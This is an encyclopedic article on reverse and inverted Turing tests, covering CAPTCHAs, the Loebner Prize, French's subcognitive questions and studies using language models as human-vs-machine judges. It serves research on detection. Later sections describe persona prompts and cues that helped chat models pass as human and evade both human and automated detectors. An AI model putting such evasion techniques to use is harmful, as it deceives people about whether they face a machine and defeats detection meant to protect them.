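# Reverse Turing tests: machines that judge whether they face a human, and what they reveal about AI systems

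## What a reverse Turing test is, and two ways to use one

In a reverse Turing test, a machine judges whether it faces a human. The name plays on the Turing test, in which a person converses with a human and a machine and must say which is which. The best-known reverse Turing test is the CAPTCHA, an automated task that websites set before granting access and that is easy for most people but hard for programs. Less visibly, classifiers sort essays and reviews into human and machine writing, and language models read chat transcripts and guess whether a human or a machine typed them. In some training methods, one program improves by trying to fool another that does the guessing.

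Some people run reverse Turing tests only to decide whether to let a visitor in. Others want to learn which features revealed that the visitor was a machine, so that they can change them. These purposes call for different experiments, and a result that serves the first can be nearly useless for the second.

### The imitation game and its relatives

The English mathematician Alan Turing described the original game in 1950 as a replacement for the question whether machines can think, which he thought "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. In the rules given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, an interrogator sits apart from a person and a machine, knows them only as X and Y, and questions both. The machine tries to make the interrogator mistake it for the person, while the person tries to help the interrogator answer correctly. Turing predicted that in about fifty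 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes, but the test can use any time limit and threshold.

*Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) sorts the many later variants by who fills each role. Adding a column for the party being tested separates the two variants that writers most often confuse.

| Name | Who judges | Whom the judge examines | Who is under test |
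|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | A person | A computer posing as a woman, and a woman | The computer |
| Standard Turing test | A person | A computer posing as a human, and a human | The computer |
| Inverted Turing test | A machine | A computer posing as a human, and a human | The judge |
| Reverse Turing test | A machine | One visitor or one text, with no known human alongside | The visitor, or whoever produced the text |
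| People posing as machines (an older, informal sense) | A person who knows chat programs well | People imitating a chat program | The imitators |

In the inverted test, which Watt proposed in 1996, the judge is the machine being tested, and it counts as intelligent if it can tell humans from machines. A reverse test does not evaluate the judge. Hernández-Orallo values the reverse test because it can be automated, since a program can examine a visitor without a real human for comparison.

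In the older sense of "reverse Turing test", a person tries to pass for a chat program, and the judge is still human. This takes some skill, because the player has to ignore part of a sentence's obvious meaning and make the kinds of mistakes such programs make. Programmers are said to be good at it. A few writers also use the name for a check in which a person attempts a machine's task using only the machine's input.

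The term is still used loosely. *Dual Turing Test* (2025) applies "reverse" to the question of whether an algorithm can tell machine-written text from human-written text, which involves no puzzle and no visitor. It also lists Toby Walsh's meta-Turing test, in which people and machines judge one another. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) extends this mutual judging to several humans and several AI systems at once. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) remove the human and have one language model decide whether it is talking to another copy of itself or to a different model imitating it.

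The same labelled transcripts can serve for an inverted test or a reverse test. In an inverted test, the experimenter evaluates the machine judge by comparing its verdicts with the true labels. In a reverse test, the experimenter assumes the judge is competent and uses its verdicts to score the witness, the person or machine whose conversation the judge examines. A reverse test can mislead if nobody has checked the judge's competence.

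### A verdict, or a list of faults

Pass/fail use means using a test's result only to accept or reject a system or a visitor. The operator of a ticket site who wants to keep out automated buyers doesn't need to know how a program gave itself away. Diagnostic use means using the test's errors and successes to find which features of a system need changing. It is useful to a company that builds simulated users, which are programs that play human customers so that another AI system can practise on them. If a judge catches the simulated customers every time, the company has to find out whether they are too polite, too long-winded or too well informed.

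Both uses start with a set of items, a set of labels, and a rate of correct answers, which is the system's detectability. With equal numbers of human and machine items, a rate of 50% means the judge is guessing. Diagnostic use needs more evidence, usually a second measurement in which the experimenter holds one feature constant and checks whether the judge's accuracy changes.

### How well the best judge can do

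There is a ceiling on any judge's accuracy, and a short formula gives it. Suppose a judge sees single texts, half of them human, and must label each one. Write P(x) for the probability that a human text is exactly the text x, and Q(x) for the probability that a machine text is x. Then:

best possible accuracy = ½ (1 + TV), where TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions are, and the sum runs over all possible texts. If each text is as likely to come from humans as from the machine, TV is 0 and the best judge scores 50%. If no text could come from both, TV is 1 and the best judge scores 100%.

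For each text, the judge's best policy is to answer "human" when P(x) is larger than Q(x) and "machine" otherwise, so each text adds half of the larger probability to the judge's accuracy. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them. Over all texts, the half-sums add up to 1, because each set of probabilities totals 1, and the half-gaps add up to TV. Halving the total, 1 + TV, gives the formula.

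TV can also be defined without a sum, as the largest gap, over every yes-or-no property a text could have, between the share of machine texts with that property and the share of human texts with it. Suppose 70% of a machine's texts run past 200 words and only 10% of human texts do. The gap for this property is 0.6. A judge that calls every text over 200 words machine-made correctly labels 70% of the machine texts and 90% of the human ones. That averages to 80%, which matches ½ (1 + 0.6) = 0.8.

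Nobody can compute TV for real prose, because there are too many possible texts and almost none appears twice. But an experimenter can use a judge's score to put a lower bound on TV. If a judge scores 80%, TV must be at least 0.6. A score of 50% is no evidence that TV is low, because a better judge might score 95% on the same texts.

Conversation complicates this because the judge picks the questions. For any fixed way of questioning, the formula still holds if whole transcripts replace the texts, but better questions can make the two distributions differ more. Mitropolsky and colleagues point out that nobody could test a machine in every possible conversational context, because there are infinitely many. They let the judge generate the contexts instead. They measure the judge's advantage, which is its accuracy minus the 50% expected from guessing, and count an imitator as successful if the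 advantage stays below a small chosen number. In Turing's own set-up, the interrogator sees both parties side by side. The best judge there can do at least as well as the formula allows, since it could ignore one of them.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a team has two chat systems, A and B, and one judge program. The team builds a test set for each system, with 500 human texts and 500 from that system. The judge labels 800 of the 1,000 texts correctly in each set, so TV is at least about 0.6 for both systems. (With 1,000 labels, the sampling error on the accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the bound could be off by 0.05.) If the team wanted to know whether either system passes for human, it can stop here, because both fail by the same margin.

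The team then matches the texts for length, so that the human and machine sets have the same mix of short, medium and long texts, and runs the judge again. Accuracy on system A falls to 52%, which on 1,000 texts is no better than guessing. Accuracy on system B falls to 79%, which is no real change.

The two systems received the same verdict but need different fixes. System A's answers were recognisable by their length, so the team can set a limit in the instructions or penalise long answers in training. Doing the same for system B would waste a month, because something other than length distinguishes its texts from human ones. To find it, the team has to keep matching the two sets of texts on one feature at a time (vocabulary, punctuation, how often the writer disagrees) until the judge's accuracy drops.

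The 52% result applies only to this judge. Because the judge was trained on texts of unequal length, it may have relied on length and learned little else. Before concluding that length was A's only fault, the team should train a new judge on the length-matched texts and check whether it finds other differences.

### A fooled judge may be a bad judge

Hernández-Orallo writes that when an imitator fools a judge, either the imitator is good or the judge is bad, or both. We cannot tell which from the verdict, because under the formula a judge's measured accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance.

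Mitropolsky and colleagues print a transcript that shows how hard it can be to judge a single case. Gemini 3.1 Pro, instructed to imitate Claude Opus 4.6, admitted during questioning that one of its earlier answers had been theatrical. Claude Opus 4.6, as judge, wrote that it would expect such an admission from a genuinely reflective Claude model, but also that the whole performance was so well calibrated as to be suspicious. It wrongly decided that it was facing another Claude. One conversation isn't enough to tell whether the imitator did well or the judge did badly.

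Cases with human judges are clearer. In the early 1970s, psychiatrists read dialogues with real paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program by Kenneth Colby that simulated one, and did no better than chance at picking out the program. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, repeats the usual explanation that people expect unresponsive answers and non sequiturs from a paranoid patient, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum replied with a model of infantile autism that responded to nothing and, he noted, would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

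### The case against contests

Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, was writing about the first Loebner Prize, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, where he served as a referee. The organisers billed it as the first real administration of the Turing test. They knew that no program of the day could pass as human in an open conversation, so they confined each conversation to one topic and forbade the judges "trickery or guile". They recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people without special knowledge of computing. Each judge spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two humans, ranked all eight from least to most human, and drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people.

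Five of the ten judges rated the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human. Its declared topic was "whimsical conversation". Much of the time it repeated the judge's own words with the pronouns swapped, sometimes wrongly, a technique familiar from Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot ELIZA. Shieber admired the choice of topic as a loophole, because nonsensical answers would count against a program discussing burgundy wines or dry martinis but could always pass as whimsy. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human discussing Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare. The scoring also produced errors. Equipment failures had cut the number of humans from four to two, and the judges knew that at least two of the eight participants were human, so anyone who rated a human as a machine was bound to rate some machine as human too.

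Shieber concluded that the Loebner Prize had no clear purpose and that its design ruled out any useful result. He contrasted it with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which British engineer Henry Kremer set up in 1959 and a team won in 1977. That prize had a definite goal just beyond what engineers could already do. He likened the Loebner Prize to an imaginary flying contest that began in 1492 and awarded a prize each year for the greatest height. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first round. With only a year until the next one, every sensible entrant builds bigger springs, and twenty-five years later the head of the committee announces that the field has made little progress. Shieber was alluding to Robert Epstein, the organiser of the real contest, who said after it that little progress had occurred in twenty-five years.

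The contest was a purely pass/fail use of the test, and it rewarded entrants for whatever changed the verdict. Shieber lists inserting random typing errors among the superficial tricks that it rewarded. The philosopher James Moor had raised a milder doubt in the 1970s. He thought that success in the game could be good inductive evidence that a machine thinks, but that the test offered little guidance for research. When a program fails, its maker doesn't learn which part to rebuild. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a similar complaint. He told Communications of the ACM that a good test has an exact goal and measures how close a system is to it, whereas the Turing test is about deceiving people.

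This may not all count against Turing. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that early AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took his proposal as a definition of the problem and never thought of staging it, and that practical contests shaped the common understanding of the test only from the 1990s. The Loebner contests stopped after 2019. Biever (2023), in *The Easy Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail*, reports that by then Loebner had died and the money had run out.

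### What open questioning can find

The main counterargument is that fixed benchmarks also have failings. Researchers publish a set of problems, systems soon match the human score, sometimes through shortcuts in the data, and researchers then replace the set with a harder one. Hernández-Orallo calls this cycle "challenge-solve-and-replace", a phrase borrowed from another scholar. Shieber saw an early form of it in the American government's yearly language-understanding evaluations. He wrote that entrants were drifting towards keyword-spotting and template-matching because those methods scored well on the restricted task.

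Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a three-party Turing test at the University of California San Diego. One reason they gave, according to Dolan (2026) in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, was that a high benchmark score might reflect memorised training data, while human judges can probe wherever they suspect a weakness. Their interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model at once, then decided which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of games when it had a persona prompt to write as an introverted young person familiar with internet slang, and in 36% when it was told only that it was taking part in a Turing test.

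GPT-4.5 both passes and fails, so the test gives no clear pass/fail result, but it is informative as a diagnosis. The model was the same in both conditions, so a paragraph of directions was enough to fix whatever gave it away under the bare instruction. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen interprets this to mean that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out what that would take. A mathematics or law exam would not have shown this, and neither would the scores alone, since ELIZA won 23% of its games and GPT-4o, a far more capable system, won 21%.

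The judges' reasons give defenders of the test less support. Most judges made small talk, and according to Dolan they tended to believe a witness was human if it made small spelling mistakes or did not know things. Typing errors were on Shieber's list of tricks, and they still work more than thirty years later. Shieber's complaint that the goal was absurdly far beyond the technology no longer applies, since language models now win the game. In a replication with fifteen-minute conversations, judges still picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. But his complaint about the test's purpose still applies when an experimenter reports only the win rate.

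Open questioning also makes the test less reliable. Hernández-Orallo objects that the interaction is too open-ended to measure the same thing each time. In the San Diego study, for example, undergraduates were slightly better judges than people recruited online, possibly because they could quiz a fellow student about the campus. Hernández-Orallo proposes having the questions asked by a machine that keeps learning and chooses, at each turn, the question likely to be most informative. Questions that every witness answers well, or that none does, don't help it tell witnesses apart.

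Mitropolsky and colleagues have tried something close to this with nine language models as both judges and imitators. The test had no fixed set of questions, yet the resulting ranking broadly agreed with standard benchmarks. The model judges relied more on science and logic questions than human judges do in ordinary Turing tests, though they also used stylistic cues. This is decent evidence that a machine can interrogate usefully, but it comes from models imitating other models, and a judge that is good at recognising other models may not be good at recognising people.

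### The debate in 2026

Researchers still disagree about what passing the Turing test would prove. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sorts them into those who think language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, those who think the models have passed but aren't intelligent, and those who deny that they have passed. Johnson reports on four San Diego academics who argued in *Nature* that human-level AI has already arrived. Bergen, at the same university, concludes more narrowly from his own experiment that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

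"The next Turing tests", published in *Science* in August 2026 by a group that includes Hernández-Orallo, proposes a different way to judge AI. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, a Cambridge University centre for AI research, the article starts from the view that researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but that its focus on human-like intelligence still influences talk of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The article proposes judging AI from three standpoints instead. "Diversity" means asking whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, rather than ranking it on a single scale that leads up to the human level. "Partnership" concerns whether people who work with the system gain or lose abilities, and "systemicity" concerns whether its use benefits society as a whole over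 the longer term. King's E-Lab's *From Imitation to Insight* reports that a Cambridge conference on the same theme reached a compatible view, that the test is not dead but has become a limiting metaphor.

A pass alone isn't useful from any of the three standpoints. The first is close to diagnostic use, since a good diagnosis gives a profile of strengths and weaknesses, but it drops the assumption that resemblance to a human is the thing to diagnose. That seems right for a tutoring program or a tool that reads scans, which doesn't need to share human traits such as making spelling mistakes.

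Some researchers still measure imitation for its own sake, and they now test it one task at a time. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 636 people with 37 AI systems on six tasks, including image captioning, word association and estimating colours. They ran 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. Testing tasks separately can reveal that a system passes as human in one and fails in another, which a single verdict on one conversation would not show. For a few kinds of system, resembling people is a requirement. A simulated customer, for example, is faulty if it never loses patience, misreads a question or makes a typing error, however capable its model is.

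## The inverted Turing test: from Watt's 1996 proposal to language models as judges

In 1996, the cognitive scientist Stuart Watt proposed the inverted Turing test, in which a machine judge should distinguish humans from machines as well as people do, but no better. For more than twenty-five years, people mainly argued about the test. Researchers can now run it because language models can read a transcript and give a verdict.

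Watt (1996), in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, argued that the ordinary Turing test depends heavily on the observer's "naive psychology", the evolved faculty people use to predict and understand one another. This faculty also inclines people to credit other things with minds, so readily, Watt thought, that they sometimes hardly attend to how the thing behaves. A human judge's verdict therefore reflects the judge as well as the machine. Watt hoped that making the machine the judge would show whether it had a naive psychology and ascribed minds as people do.

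Watt also wanted to correct an imbalance that the sociologist Harry Collins had described. In conversation, people repair a machine's mistakes, often without noticing, but machines can't repair people's mistakes. In the inverted test, the machine has to do the interpreting.

### What the machine judge has to do

Robert French, a psychologist then at the University of Liège, quotes Watt's rule in his 2000 review of the debate, *The Turing Test: the first 50 years*. The machine must be "unable to distinguish between two humans" or between a human and a machine that passes the ordinary Turing test, but it must pick out any machine that human judges can.

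The rule is easier to apply in symbols. Write h(w) for the accuracy of human judges on witnesses of kind w, and m(w) for the accuracy of the machine judge on the same witnesses. The machine passes if

m(w) ≈ h(w) for every kind of witness w.

A machine judge's average accuracy doesn't show whether it passes Watt's test. Suppose people catch one chat program 90% of the time and can only guess about another, so that they average 70%. A machine judge that guesses about the first program and catches the second 90% of the time also averages 70%, but it fails the test because its results are the reverse of people's. A judge that always catches both programs fails too, because people can't tell the second program from a human.

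Watt pointed out that half of the rule is trivial to satisfy, since a program can simulate an inability to discriminate by tossing a coin. He thought the other half, matching people where they succeed, would require much the same background knowledge and common sense as passing the ordinary test.

Watt foresaw that a program judging a copy of itself might recognise it through inside knowledge, much as one of two separated twins could identify the other by asking about eye colour. He wanted experimenters to choose the participants so that this couldn't happen. The problem remains for anyone who asks a language model to judge conversations with the same model.

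### Objections to the test

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord replied in 1996 that the inverted test was "provably redundant", and French agrees in a review that the standard test can simulate it. Roughly, the interrogator in a standard test may ask anything, and so could paste in two conversations and ask the witness which speaker is human.

Watt conceded most of this. He agreed that an ordinary test with no time limit and a sufficiently critical interrogator should detect whether a machine has a naive psychology. But he doubted that people could conduct such a test, because they are too quick to attribute minds to things. He claimed that the inverted test was better in practice, if not in principle. That seems a reasonable defence, because two tests can be equivalent in theory while only one yields hundreds of verdicts that an experimenter can count.

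Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes had already argued that AI researchers should abandon the Turing test as a goal, and they thought the inverted version was just as bad.

French's own objection went to what a pass would prove. He described a program with no mind at all that could pass.

### French's questions and the mindless judge

The program uses a method that French had devised against the ordinary test. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he accepted that a machine that passed would have to be intelligent, but he doubted that anyone could build one that would pass without having lived a human life. He proposed catching machines with "subcognitive" questions, which draw on the unconscious associations that people build up by living in a human body and culture. For example, on a scale from 1 to 10, how good is "Flugly" as the name of a glamorous Hollywood actress,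 or of a teddy bear? How would you rate banana splits as medicine? Most people have never considered these questions, yet they can answer at once, and people from the same culture tend to give similar answers.

French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, explains how an interrogator would use them. Before the test, she writes a long list of such questions and puts them to a large random sample of the population that the human contestant will come from. The distribution of their answers is the human profile. During the test, she asks both candidates every question and names as human the one whose answers are statistically closer to the profile. French gives no formula for closeness, but a simple one would do. She can add up (rᵢ − μᵢ)² over all the questions, where rᵢ is the candidate's rating for question i and μᵢ is the average human rating, and choose the candidate with the smaller total.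 A machine might guess a few answers correctly, but to pass it has to match people's answers over the whole list.

Some of French's questions depend on human anatomy. If you press your palms together, fold down both middle fingers until the knuckles touch, and try to part the other fingers a pair at a time, the ring fingers won't separate. Another of his experiments flashes letters on the screen where they fall in a human eye's blind spot, so a witness who reads them all is not human. French did not think that any of this measured intelligence. He objected that the Turing test is far too hard and would reject even a highly intelligent being that had eyes on its knees.

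The mindless judge is a short program that does what this interrogator does. It stores the questions and the average human answers, puts the questions to both candidates, and labels as human the one whose answers are closer to the average. It would detect machines that lack human associations, but it could not distinguish a person from a machine whose answers fit the profile. It therefore appears to satisfy both halves of Watt's rule without ascribing mental states to either candidate. The program contains all the knowledge that Watt thought a judge would need, but that knowledge came from the people who answered the survey.

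Whether the program passes depends on whose accuracy it has to match. It would perfectly match an expert interrogator using the same survey, because both would be doing the same thing. It would probably fail if compared with ordinary people, who make small talk and miss a great deal, because it would be too accurate. French's objection is therefore strongest against the most rigorous version of Watt's test.

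### Can text statistics answer the questions?

The mindless judge only works if machines can't reproduce the human profile. Peter Turney, of the National Research Council of Canada, argued that a program without a body could get a long way by counting words. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, used a method called PMI-IR, which he had built to recognise synonyms. It sends queries to a search engine, in this case AltaVista, which then indexed about 350 million English web pages. In its simpler form the association between a word and a candidate partner is

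score = (pages where the two occur within ten words of each other) ÷ (pages containing the partner).

PMI-IR scored about 74% on 80 synonym questions from a standard test of English for foreign students. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%.

For the Flugly questions, Turney reasoned that people judge an invented name by similar names, so he searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu". Such words appeared near "actress" on 1 of 12,216 pages about glamorous actresses, near "accountant" on 4 of 21,682 pages that mentioned movies, and near "bear" on 421 of 508,833 pages about teddy bears. Converted to a scale from 1 to 10, these proportions gave ratings of 1 for the actress, 2 for an accountant in a film with the comedian W. C. Fields, and 10 for the teddy bear. French had put the three in the same order. The program also rated coconut shells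 above radios, and radios above banana peels, as musical instruments. Turney fixed each query in advance and allowed himself a single attempt, to avoid adjusting the queries until the answers looked right.

Some of these ratings are based on very little evidence. The single page for the actress described a milk advertising campaign, and the matching word was "Fluid", from the name of the milk processors' board. Newly cut grass received the top rating for smell because one page out of 102 had the word "nice" nearby and none had "bad". Turney based his claim that the answers looked human on an informal survey, and he presented the work as a first attempt that showed what was possible.

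French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tested the same program, PMI-IR, on new questions. They asked 26 Willamette University undergraduates to rate lawyers as sharks, telephones, kangaroos, slimeballs and other things. The students put slimeballs near the top, but PMI-IR gave slimeballs its lowest rating, 1.06, below kangaroos at 1.17. French and Labiouse then had the program rate twenty common first names, ten men's and ten women's, as names for a father and again as names for a mother. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.99, and "John" got the highest rating in both.

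That second test is a good example of diagnostic use, because the pattern of answers points to the cause. The word "father" usually has "mother" somewhere near it, so a program that counts neighbouring words gives nearly the same answer for both. The counts don't represent the fact that fathers are men. The method had worked on synonyms because writers avoid repeating a word and use its synonyms nearby, but that reason doesn't apply here. Hardly anybody writes about banana splits and medicine together. French and Labiouse argue that people can still rate the pairing because they remember things like the ice cream that followed a tonsil operation.

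They also made an argument that doesn't depend on PMI-IR's weaknesses. A well-informed interrogator would know about the program and could run her whole list of questions through it beforehand, keeping only those it didn't answer as people do. To avoid detection, a machine would have to answer all such questions like a human, not just many of them. This argument is strong against a program the interrogator can try out in advance, but weaker against one she has never seen. It also shifts the dispute from whether a machine can answer such questions to how many it still can't.

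In *Moving beyond the Turing Test* (2012), French conceded that a computer with enough recorded human experience, properly analysed, could answer questions about people's feelings and reactions that would have been hopeless ten years earlier. He still expected it to fail on questions about the body. He allowed that someone might post the answer to the ring-finger puzzle on the web, but said there were thousands of other quirks. He concluded that researchers should stop trying to build machines that pass the test. Language models have since passed five-minute Turing tests, though mostly against judges who made small talk. Those results don't show how a model would do against an interrogator who had first surveyed people's answers to a list of questions.

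### GPT-4 in the judge's seat

Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, used two language models as judges in a version of Watt's test. They took 500 transcripts from more than 6,000 live Turing tests that Jones and Bergen had run online before their three-party experiment. Half of the witnesses were people, and the rest were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 under various prompts, and ELIZA. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each read the transcripts one at a time and gave a verdict, a confidence level and a reason. In addition, 109 students at the University of California San Diego each read 50 of the same transcripts. Using transcripts makes the test easier to run than the one Watt had in mind, but readers can't choose the questions, which is a large part of a judge's work.

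The people who had conducted the original conversations correctly judged whether they were talking to a human or a machine 64.8% of the time. The students who read the conversations were right 48.6% of the time, GPT-4 36.4% and GPT-3.5 31.4%. GPT-4 judged the real humans to be human only 34.8% of the time, but the most successful GPT-4 witness 70.9% of the time. The students also judged that witness human more often than the real humans, but by a smaller margin (78% to 58.2%). Both models identified ELIZA as a machine every time.

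Rathi and colleagues concluded from this poor result that asking a language model outright does not work as a way to detect AI in conversations. But half of the witnesses were human, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, and GPT-3.5 was right only 31.4% of the time. To be wrong that often, it must have been responding to a real difference between the humans and the machines but attaching the labels the wrong way round. Reversing its verdicts would have given 68.6% accuracy, higher than that of the people who had asked the questions. Rathi and colleagues suggest that because a model's own writing imitates human text, it may lack the finer distinctions needed to tell the two apart. That would explain guessing better than it explains consistent reversal. A simpler possibility is that both models associated machines with ELIZA-like answers, and so classified fluent, helpful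 ones as human.

GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58% when it read a sample of 50 transcripts in sequence with its earlier verdicts still in view, although nobody told it which verdicts were correct. Rathi and colleagues say this nearly equals the student readers' accuracy, which they give there as 58.2%. Elsewhere they give the readers' accuracy as 48.6% and use 58.2% for the share of real humans the readers recognised, so the comparison appears to be a mistake. With 50 transcripts, the sampling error is also about 14 points either way.

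For Watt's purposes, agreement on individual cases is more informative than the averages. GPT-4 and the students gave the same verdict on 56% of transcripts, not much more than expected by chance, while the two language models agreed with each other on 69%. Rathi and colleagues infer that any model of minds these systems have differs systematically from the human one. The low agreement is decent evidence of that difference, though the students agreed with the original interrogators on only 55% of transcripts. If people agree with one another no more than that, there is no single human standard for the machine to meet.

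The reasons judges gave for their verdicts did not reflect these differences. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, sort the reasons into categories, and the results were very similar for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the students. All three most often cited unnatural responses when they decided a witness was a machine, and plausible answers and an informal tone when they decided it was human. Because the judges gave similar reasons for different verdicts, their explanations reveal little about how they decided, and collecting such explanations may be of limited use for improving a chat system.

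Finally, Rathi and colleagues tried two statistical methods. One measures how probable the witness's words are according to a small language model, on the theory that machines choose more predictable words. It was right 62% of the time overall, but only 47.2% of the time for the best GPT-4 witness, whose wording was about as predictable as a person's. The other, called curvature, measures how the probability changes when a program alters a few words, because small changes tend to make machine text less probable. It was right 69% of the time, more often than any of the human or language-model judges. The researchers chose the cut-off for each method using the same 500 transcripts they scored, so both figures somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy.

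### Inverse Turing Bench

Two years later, the best language models no longer reversed the labels. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) turned the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's three-party experiment into a benchmark of 557 pairs of dialogues. The judge reads both dialogues in a pair and says which one has the human witness. The machine witnesses were ELIZA, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Llama 405B, an open model from Meta. In nearly half of the pairs, the machine had that experiment's persona prompt, which told it to act like a shy young internet user.

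GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right on 89.41% of the pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 77.92% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 75.94%. The human interrogators had been right on 54.58%, even though they could ask their own questions. Newer and larger models generally did better. Extra reasoning made little difference to the top models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with maximum reasoning (58.35%) than with none (63.20%). GPT-3.5 came last with 39.86%, still reliably worse than chance. Reversing its answers would give 60.14%, the same score as the much later Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning.

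These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because it is easier to choose between two dialogues than to label one. GPTZero itself shows the size of the effect. It labelled only 77.38% of single dialogues correctly. To label one dialogue, a judge needs a fixed cut-off between "human" and "machine", whereas with a pair it only has to say which one scores higher. A textbook model puts a number on this. Suppose the judge's scores for humans and for machines follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres lie d standard deviations apart, and write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Then:

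accuracy on single dialogues = Φ(d/2), and accuracy on pairs = Φ(d/√2).

An accuracy of 77% on single dialogues means d is about 1.5, which predicts roughly 86% on pairs. GPTZero did slightly better than that.

Hager and colleagues also checked whether superficial patterns revealed the correct answers. A classifier that used weighted frequencies of the witnesses' words scored 47.04%, no better than guessing. DistilBERT, a small language model they trained on the correct labels, scored 78.46% on dialogues it hadn't seen. The transcripts therefore contain patterns that a small model can learn, though not from word counts alone, so the benchmark is fairest to judges that haven't trained on it.

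### Where each judge fails

The breakdown by type of witness reveals much more than the ranking about what the judges respond to. ELIZA was the machine in 61 of the pairs, and GPTZero's accuracy on those fell to 59.02%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. ELIZA's simple word-swapping rules don't leave the statistical traces that language models do, although a reader can see at once that something is wrong. Hager and colleagues describe GPTZero as "more of an LLM detector than an AI detector".

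Persona prompts had the opposite effect. GPTZero's accuracy hardly moved, while the language models and the human interrogators did far worse.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without a persona prompt | Machine with a persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.92% | 95.80% | 59.04% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.94% | 93.36% | 57.56% |
| Human interrogators | 54.58% | 68.53% | 39.85% |

GPTZero did better than Opus only on witnesses given persona prompts, so those witnesses account for its overall lead. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of witnesses. Calculating from the published counts, GPTZero was right about 93% of the time when the machine was a language model of any kind, and Opus about 75%. ELIZA made up 11% of the machine witnesses. If it had made up more than about 30%, with every other result unchanged, Opus would have come first. GPTZero is the better choice for a website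 that mainly expects current language models, but a website that expects unfamiliar kinds of program has reason to run Opus as well.

Statistical detectors also vary in accuracy. DetectGPT, an open-source program that uses curvature, scored 46.32% on these pairs, although curvature had been the best method in the 2024 study. The later witnesses may have been harder for it to classify, or differences between the two teams' set-ups may have affected the result. The success of a commercial product therefore doesn't show that simple statistics are enough.

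For someone who builds simulated users, the table is more useful than the leaderboard. The persona that worked on human interrogators also hid most of the machines' faults from the language models acting as judges. Its prompt, which Hager and colleagues print, forbids full stops at the ends of sentences and apostrophes in contractions, keeps most replies under five words, and tells the model not to show wide knowledge or try hard to seem human. It also supplies several months of news that a person would have heard about.

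All these instructions changed together, so the result can't show which of them fooled the judges. Perhaps the short replies mattered most, because they gave the judges less evidence.

Hager and colleagues analyzed the judges' errors in more detail than they have published. They withheld the finer analysis because a detailed list of the cues that give machines away could lead people to tune their systems to this benchmark without improving them more broadly. They also warn that others could use the data to train models that are harder to detect. The decision is understandable, since a benchmark remains a useful measure partly because nobody knows exactly what it rewards, but developers need that information to correct their systems. The secrecy is only partial, because anyone can download the dialogue pairs and look for cues, and the printed persona prompt already suggests several.

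### What is left of Watt's test

Under a literal reading of Watt's rule, every judge at the top of the leaderboard fails because it is more accurate than people. When the witnesses were machines with persona prompts, people were right only 39.85% of the time, so they usually mistook the machine for a human. A judge that ascribed minds as people do would make this mistake about as often. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, had the overall average closest to that of people, at 55.12% compared with 54.58%. This doesn't show that it has the most human understanding of minds, which is another reason why judges have to be compared with people witness by witness.

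Opus and GPT-5.5 have trouble with the same witnesses as people do. The persona prompt lowered their scores by 37 and 36 points, and the human interrogators' by 29. The models may be relying on some of the same cues as people, such as tone and displays of knowledge, but using them better. They may also have an unfair advantage, because both came out later than the witnesses they judged, and Hager and colleagues note that their training data could have included those witnesses' writing.

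Hager and colleagues ask whether the test is a valid measure of a judge's ability to model other minds, given that GPTZero, a statistical detector, can separate humans from machines better than every language model. GPTZero hasn't strictly passed Watt's test, since it exceeds human accuracy instead of matching it. But Watt expected that even telling humans from machines would require broad common sense, and GPTZero's results are strong evidence against that.

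A mindless program could probably match people too. DistilBERT learned from the correct labels, but an experimenter could train it on the interrogators' verdicts instead. If it learned them well, it would reproduce people's mistakes as well as their correct judgments. It would then meet Watt's rule with no more naive psychology than a spam filter, as French's survey program was supposed to do. The maker of a chat system might use such a classifier to estimate how often the system would fool people, which an expert detector can't do.

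Watt's test can be at least partly fixed by comparing human and machine judges only on kinds of witness that were absent from the machine's training. People can judge, to some extent, a kind of speaker they have never met, which a classifier fitted to old verdicts may be unable to do. ELIZA may have been an unfamiliar witness for GPTZero, which performed close to chance on it.

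## CAPTCHAs as a gate against programs

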